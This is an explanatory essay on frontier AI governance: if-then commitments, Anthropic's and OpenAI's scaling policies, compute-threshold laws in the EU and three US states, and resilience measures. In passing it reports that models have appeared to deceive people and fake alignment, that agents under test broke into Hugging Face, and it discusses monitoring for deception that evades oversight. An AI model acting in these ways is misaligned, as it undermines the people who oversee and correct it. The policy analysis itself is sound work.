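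They might not be able to count on Anthropic's lobbyists either. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, says the only federal bill the company has promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

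## Anthropic's scaling policy and if-then commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their 2026 pauses as events unfolded. With an if-then commitment, a developer tries to settle such a decision in advance. It promises to have specified safeguards in place if one of its models shows a specified dangerous capability, and to stop if those safeguards are missing. Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to stop, and less than nine months later it announced that it had met one of the policy's most important thresholds.

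### Karnofsky's design

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023, explained their design in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. The paper's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone trying to build a chemical or biological weapon.

The developer starts by naming a capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model reaches one such tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests defining "substantial" as above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months.

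Nobody can test that directly without making weapons, so developers need approximations. They could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks about as hard as the real steps, and compare those with the model's help to those without it. Such trials are slow and expensive. Asking the model questions about biology is much cheaper, but answering them is also much easier than guiding a novice through a whole project. So a model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the tripwire, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting once the tests suggest the tripwire is near.

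The safeguards must reliably stop determined users from getting the dangerous advice out of the model. They must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse. A developer that can't do both isn't allowed to release the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

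People can agree to this without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects the capability next year expects strong safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than tests. Suppose tests cost $10 million a year and safeguards cost $500 million. If the capability hasn't arrived after ten years, the developer has spent $100 million on tests and nothing on safeguards. (The figures are invented, and a wide buffer makes the bargain worse, because a model may pass the early tests and then never become dangerous.)

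Karnofsky thought the design worked best against a few large, preventable disasters, and less well against harm that builds up from many small incidents. He also warned that voluntary promises wouldn't keep companies from racing towards large profits. He hoped regulators could start turning proven commitments into law in as little as two years.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. At that level, Anthropic would make the model's weights hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal, and protect the model strongly against misuse. The company promised to pause release and development as needed to meet these standards.

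Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his February 2026 defence of the new version, Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. Researchers prioritised filters that block such requests largely because of the policy. Other staff then had to build the filters into the company's products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run the filters too. He thinks much of this would have stalled without a public goal that everybody knew about.

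He is less sure about the security work. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 had to prevent theft by sophisticated employees who already had access to the weights. The company also put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as weights harder to steal. He worries that more ordinary security work suffered as a result.

The next levels, which most people took to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, were far harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably require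 help from national security agencies.

### Why version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause

In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic separated what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do by itself. It publishes its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and assesses its models in a Risk Report every three to six months. It no longer promises to stop if it misses a goal.

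Karnofsky, who led the change, defends it by arguing that a pause by one company would do little good, because some rivals close behind would see it as an opportunity. He also argues that a pause would be hard to justify in public, because there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position might seem to be raising a false alarm.

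His third reason is that the policy made it harder to assess models honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a very damaging pause. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below those thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This pressure is a good reason not to let a company's own staff decide whether it must pause. It would also support keeping the promise to pause and giving the decision to an outside body, but no such body had that power.

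Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, which makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. In the second part, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't follow the rules it recommends to others, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

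Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, and that stopping unilaterally was never a core goal. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to continue if its rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Even so, Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and his own 2024 paper had described the company as committed to pausing.

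Version 3.0 keeps part of the escape clause. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Readers would learn about the danger, but the reporting requirement wouldn't prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

The dispute continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed the abandoned promise among the reasons to doubt it. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Those sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but a company that makes them can still abandon a promise if keeping it requires too great a sacrifice.

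### Whether Anthropic has crossed its research threshold

The best test of the new policy so far involves its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees, or expects, two years' worth of progress in one year.

Under the conditions Zinner lists for the second way, progress must double relative to the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. The company also compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even more acceleration. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity, or double its progress by hiring, without meeting the threshold.

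In August, Anthropic said its models hadn't met the threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had met it by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Three days later, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, and METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

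In its latest determination, announced on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. In a document dated 9 November, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the 10 November determination didn't rest on current models. So Anthropic reached Cotra's conclusion on partly different grounds.

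Relying on expectations makes sense here because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admits it has missed such an acceleration before. But outsiders can't check a private forecast. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public report, and it hasn't told investors which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish's promise that the company's own analysis would explain where it stands relative to the policy.

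Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time it reached this threshold, Anthropic planned to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. Zinner describes this monitoring as recording all critical work and having AI look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Yet when Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was also considering changing the policy to keep people in control of developing new models.

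Anthropic then delayed its next model by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had set up restricted computing clusters and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws.

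Anthropic therefore did roughly what an if-then commitment would have required, nine months after it stopped promising to do so. But it chose the standard itself and can decide when it has met that standard. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, though this condition has no test or deadline.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used similar thresholds. In the version Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or below after safeguards, and could keep developing it only if the rating was high or below.

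GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

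Under the 2024 wording, releasing such a model wouldn't necessarily break the rules, because only the rating after safeguards counted. The outcome depended on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were good enough, and the release came less than four weeks after the first warning. The incident that led to OpenAI's September pause was a failure of internal controls, not of the released model's refusals, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to check both.

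### How early the trigger has to be

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer has to start before its models are dangerous. If the safeguards take T months and capability doubles every D months, capability will double T/D times while the developer is building them. The trigger therefore has to sit at this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−T/D)

Suppose the safeguards take 12 months. If capability doubles every four months, it will double three times in that period, so the trigger has to be at one eighth of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every seven months, it will double about 1.7 times, so the trigger can be at about three tenths of that level.

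| Time to build the safeguards | Trigger with 4-month doubling | Trigger with 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |
| 36 months | 0.2% | 3% |

For example, if the danger began when a model could complete 40-hour hacking tasks half the time, the trigger in the 12-month row would be five or 12 hours. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has shown that danger begins at a particular time horizon or that every dangerous capability doubles at a steady rate.

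The later the trigger, the longer the developer has to pause while it finishes the safeguards. For example, if the trigger is set at half the dangerous capability level, capability doubles every four months, and the safeguards take 12 months, the developer reaches the dangerous level after four months and has to wait another eight.

The bottom row helps explain Anthropic's trouble with the higher levels. If protecting weights from state-backed attackers takes three years, a company whose models double in capability every four months has to start work when its models are at about one five-hundredth of the dangerous level. At that point, the danger would seem too remote to justify the expense, but if the company waits until the danger is obvious, it has to stop scaling for years while it finishes that work.

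Three complications push the trigger lower still:

- A developer that tests every three months may discover that a model passed the trigger almost three months ago. It should plan for 15 months instead of 12, which moves the trigger from 12.5% to about 7%.
- If AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress just after the trigger, capability doubles every two months. The 12 months then contain six doublings, and the trigger should have been at one sixty-fourth.
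- Measurements may be too imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, which is wider than the whole three-doubling buffer.

A company can ease the problem by separating the decision to prepare from the decision to stop. It could start slow work, such as securing model weights, based on a forecast, and stop only if a model approaches the dangerous level before that work is finished. A false alarm would then use some engineering time but wouldn't delay a product.

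### Vague thresholds, saturated tests and rewritten rules

Critics of if-then commitments can argue that the research threshold is vague. METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3, includes values below and above a doubling, and reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a "substantial part". More precise wording would help a little, but it wouldn't make the measurements more certain.

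The usual response to this uncertainty is to put the burden of proof on the developer, which must apply the safeguards once it can't rule out the capability. Anthropic did this with ASL-3, and OpenAI did it with its August controls. This prevents a company from using uncertainty as an excuse to wait, but the company may then maintain costly safeguards for a long time without ever learning whether the danger was real, which is how Anthropic ended up in Karnofsky's grey zone.

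Saturated tests, on which models already score near the maximum, create a similar difficulty because they can't show that a model is far below the threshold. Developers can replace them with more realistic tests, such as laboratory trials with volunteers, but these are slow. If a trial takes six months and capability doubles every four, then by the time the results arrive, the newest models will be almost three times as capable as the one tested. If a model's tests are saturated, its developer should therefore assume that it has crossed the threshold, unless there is other evidence that the model is safe.

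Companies can also rewrite their rules, as Anthropic did. Karnofsky replies that people who know little about future AI will write some bad rules, and that a company shouldn't have to keep them just because it published them. He is right that some rules will need to change, but a company will be most tempted to find fault with a rule when the rule is about to cost it money. It could reduce that temptation by delaying when changes take effect and by keeping the old rules for any model already in training. But it could rewrite those promises too, so only a law or a contract with outsiders would bind it.

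Some critics think the conditions for pausing have already been met. They suggest that a careful person writing if-then commitments in 2020 would have included stopping if AI appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done things that look like both. These critics want companies to honour "retroactive if-then commitments", which means pausing until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place.

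A defender of current policy can reply that a promise from 2020 would have been a poor guide, because nobody knew then that models would behave this way while still too weak to do much harm. Deceptive behaviour in a test also doesn't show that a model can cause a catastrophe, and a pause that lasts until researchers agree has no clear end. The critics answer that precautions should respond to possible danger, because proof may come too late. They are also right that people get used to each new system and stop being alarmed by behaviour that would once have shocked them. Before changing a threshold, a company could at least publish what the old one would have required of its current models.

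### If scaling stops, and if it continues

If progress stops well below the trigger, the design works as Karnofsky intended, and developers have spent little beyond the cost of testing. If it stops between the trigger and the dangerous level, they have built some safeguards they didn't need, although securing model weights is worthwhile anyway.

A plateau above the dangerous level is harder to manage. The leading companies would have to maintain their safeguards indefinitely while the same capability became cheaper for everyone else. Karnofsky expects falling costs to bring in more developers, some of whom won't have made any commitments. Commitments by a few leaders would then cover a shrinking share of the danger, even though frontier models had stopped improving.

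If scaling continues, if-then commitments work for safeguards that developers can build faster than the danger grows. Anthropic's filters against weapons advice are the best example so far. Slower work, such as protecting model weights from governments, needs very early triggers or a stop that can last for months or years, and nothing binds either company to stop for that long.

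## Laws that apply above a threshold of training compute

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all start from the amount of compute used to train a model when deciding which AI developers their laws cover. None of the four laws caps that amount, but developers whose models exceed a threshold have to assess them, report accidents and publish information about how they manage the risks.

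### The four laws

The EU has the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of its AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", and they treat it as a possible source of large-scale harm. Article 55 requires the company to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's page on Article 52. These rules apply from 2 August 2025, according to Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*. The Act as adopted also lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

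California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains or starts to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These "frontier developers" must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They also must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

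Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what safeguards they use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could inform officials about unreleased models like those METR studied at Anthropic.

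SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the company's capability triggers become legal duties. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking this rule.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought its duties were too vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two triggers as California's law and similar duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also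 file a statement naming their owners and pay for the new state office that supervises them.

Illinois copied the triggers and the 72-hour limit. It was also the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

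| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue trigger for further duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit of compliance | No | No | No | Yearly |
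| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

The Illinois penalties come from the bill that the state Senate passed. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large developers face them. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The EU's 3% penalty would be about $2 billion on a year's revenue at that pace, which is a much stronger reason to comply. New York's original penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

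The three states also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so any duty to report it would probably depend on the deception clause.

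### Counting a model's training compute

Someone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it trained on can estimate its compute with the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the American one. Outsiders can check such a figure against the hardware. Meta's 16,000 H100s can each do about 10^15 operations a second, and at 40% of top speed they would need about 69 days for the run. An inspector who found that they had run for a year would know that the estimate was incomplete.

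Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

Besides pre-training compute, the state laws count compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. The EU's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, also include compute used to generate synthetic data. None of the four laws counts compute that a finished model uses for reasoning.

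### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer has to plan its training compute before training starts, but it can't be sure of a model's abilities until it has tested the model. California's SB 53 requires officials reviewing its thresholds to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple it is to determine whether it applies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets all three criteria better than benchmark scores, which depend on the choice of tests and on how hard the developer tries to get a good result.

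The EU makes better use of this early warning than the states do, because it requires a company to give notice once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. The state laws cover a developer from the start of training, but they don't require a report on a new model until its release, and the report doesn't have to include the amount of compute. Outsiders may still be unable to tell which models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

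A high threshold also spares small developers. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of the chip's top speed. If an hour costs $2, an illustrative assumption, the run costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But computing power gets cheaper. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much every year, the 10^26 run will cost only about $28 million after four years. By then, small companies will rely more on the revenue trigger for protection.

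### How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

A compute threshold works best if developers can reach a dangerous capability only through ever-larger training runs. Better algorithms weaken that link. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 after log(10)/log(3), or about 2.1 years. A model with that capability would then be at the EU threshold and far below the American one. Efficiency may be growing anywhere from two- to sixfold a year, so the timing is uncertain:

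| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The threshold may lose its value more slowly than the table implies, because some new methods help mainly at large scale. But a developer can get some of the benefit of a very expensive run without repeating it by training a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. New York's original law addressed this by covering smaller models with similar capabilities if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendments removed that clause.

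Longer reasoning also weakens the threshold. According to the estimates Ord used, 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26 FLOP by reasoning for about 32 times as long, and the extra compute wouldn't count toward the legal threshold. The estimates are rough and won't hold for every task, but leaving out inference compute matters more as companies rely more on reasoning.

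### The debate since 2024

The American figure of 10^26 goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report training runs above it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. While it was in force, researchers argued over whether such thresholds made sense.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They considered training compute the best measure then available for finding models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk, can be measured early, and can be verified by outsiders. But they called it an imperfect measure of risk and argued that it should only determine which models regulators examine, and that tests of those models should determine which safeguards are necessary. They expected governments to update the thresholds and add other measures.

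Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was much more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples was Cohere's Aya 23, which outperformed the older BLOOM despite having 8 billion parameters to BLOOM's 176 billion. She recommended adjusting the thresholds as models change, combined with a wider index of risk.

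Several of Hooker's worries came true within about a year. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, on top of V3. Reinforcement learning still took little extra compute, so R1 probably stayed well below even the EU's threshold, though it was near the frontier in January 2025. Later that year, a regulator who ranked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would probably have scrutinized GPT-4.5 more closely, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

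Still, the companies with the best models also have the most compute, so the threshold remains a reasonable way to find them, as Heim and Koessler intended. It is a bad way to separate safe models from dangerous ones. The problem with the three state laws is that a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can't qualify as a frontier model, whatever it can do.

### Ways to keep a threshold useful

The EU can respond to a model like R1 through one of the two routes in Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. This route lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the largest models. The Commission can act by itself or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can consider factors such as the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. A company may also argue that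 a model above the threshold poses no such risk, though Mishcon de Reya points out that the Commission can reject an argument without enough evidence.

The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule adopted under powers already in the law. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware change, and supplemented with benchmarks. A delegated act is quicker than a new law, but the Commission still has to notice that the threshold is outdated and agree on a new one.

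California's revision process is weaker because only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after. If a new definition took effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed SB 53, the compute needed for a given capability would already have fallen about 12-fold, assuming it falls threefold each year. The first reports with recommended updates are due in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

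Officials also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Under SB 53, they are to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", which suggests raising it as training runs grow. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold that keeps up with them will rise from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold meant to catch the same dangerous capability would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period. Both aims are sensible, but the resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of 225. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may be necessary.

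A trigger based on the company avoids some of these problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes one that could use measures such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. A company that spends billions would stay covered if it switched to smaller models, longer reasoning or a method not yet invented. The state laws provide only part of this benefit, because their revenue test applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold, and most of the duties concern models above it.

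Revenue is also an odd measure of danger. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a model with 10^27 FLOP and sell nothing. It would still have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit. New York's original test, $100 million of compute spending on frontier models, would have covered it. A small company that finds a dangerous new method on a modest budget would escape all of these tests, so the EU's power to designate individual models is valuable.

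Illinois's audits address a different weakness, the need to trust a company's account of itself. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report whether the company has followed the law, how good its internal controls are and where it has departed from the rules. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework may not assess whether the framework itself is adequate, and a company that wrongly claims to be below the threshold won't hire an auditor. California lawmakers also considered audits, and the California State Assembly's *SB 53* describes a version that would have required them from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

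### If frontier capability stops rising

Most of these duties would still be worth keeping if AI capabilities plateaued. Developers would still need to protect the weights of their best models and report incidents. SB 53's protection for employees who report serious dangers would matter just as much, and perhaps more if companies cut their safety budgets. Reports on new models cost little, though they would become less informative.

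The thresholds would cause more trouble. If training efficiency kept improving while frontier capability did not advance, developers could within a few years match that capability with less compute than any of the four thresholds. Officials would then need to lower the thresholds. If efficiency stopped improving too, they could leave them unchanged.

If funding crashed, a developer whose revenue fell below $500 million would lose its "large" status under the revenue test the following year, even though its models would be just as capable. Read literally, the state laws might not count an investor who bought a bankrupt laboratory's weights as a frontier developer, because the definition covers people who train such models and doesn't mention people who acquire them. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the duties to whoever holds the weights.

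### Enforcement and the threat of federal override

New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until January 2027. California has been able to seek penalties throughout 2026, but its public records law exempts the incident reports and internal risk assessments, so outsiders can't easily judge how well companies have complied. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027.

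No federal statute had overridden the state laws by early December 2026, despite several attempts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already displace some state AI laws. Political pressure has had more effect. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same triggers as California's died in the state senate after the White House objected.

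Companies may follow the state rules everywhere in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws already amount to a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also applies only above 10^26 FLOP. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would preserve more protective state laws. She hasn't released the full text.

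Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Under Trahan's outline, a state might be able to respond to better algorithms by setting its own lower threshold, if the courts agreed that this made its law more protective.

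## Resilience measures backed by both sides of the forecasting dispute

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital builds resilience when it updates its software, because the update protects it from anyone who tries to exploit the old flaw, with or without AI. The hospital doesn't have to guess which models will be dangerous, the way lawmakers do when they set a compute threshold.

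Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The two computer scientists had previously said it was too early to declare model scaling dead. By November they had signed a joint statement with the forecasters who wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. The two groups expect very different futures but support several of the same measures.

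### Capability and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity. They divide its spread through society into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model, that makes AI more capable. Companies then turn it into products. Next, people and organisations decide to use the products. Finally, and more slowly, firms, habits and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model doesn't immediately change the economy.

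Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it still accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in testing revealed that the doctor already suspected an infection.

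Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if its capabilities keep rising fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn readers against adopting their view because GPT-5 was disappointing or dropping it because of a breakthrough.

This argument works better for jobs than for risks. The guide claims that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument about whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

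### The trouble with probabilities of catastrophe

One way to judge a policy is to multiply the cost of the disaster it would prevent by the disaster's probability, then compare the result with the policy's cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a law costing $50 billion would prevent it. If the probability is 1%, the law prevents an average loss of $100 billion and is worth having. If it is 0.01%, the average loss is $1 billion, so the law costs more than it saves.

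Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk often differ by this much or more, and that nobody can tell which is right. Car insurers have records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and restricting AI might even increase the risk.

Some uncertainty can be reduced, however. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More data won't settle the chance of nuclear war this way, because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put the risk of catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid, and they want governments to fund research that could show whether the danger is real.

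They also have a political objection. A government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act now, through policies that produce evidence and do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) nonetheless groups their view with that of California politicians who opposed an AI safety bill in 2024 because there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach still requires some estimates of probability. A government deciding whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion on securing hospitals has to consider how likely a serious attack is.

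### Spreading defences and control

Their programme has four parts:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and capacity, through research, technical staff in government and openness from developers
- preparing direct defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers
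- preventing a few organisations from controlling AI, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

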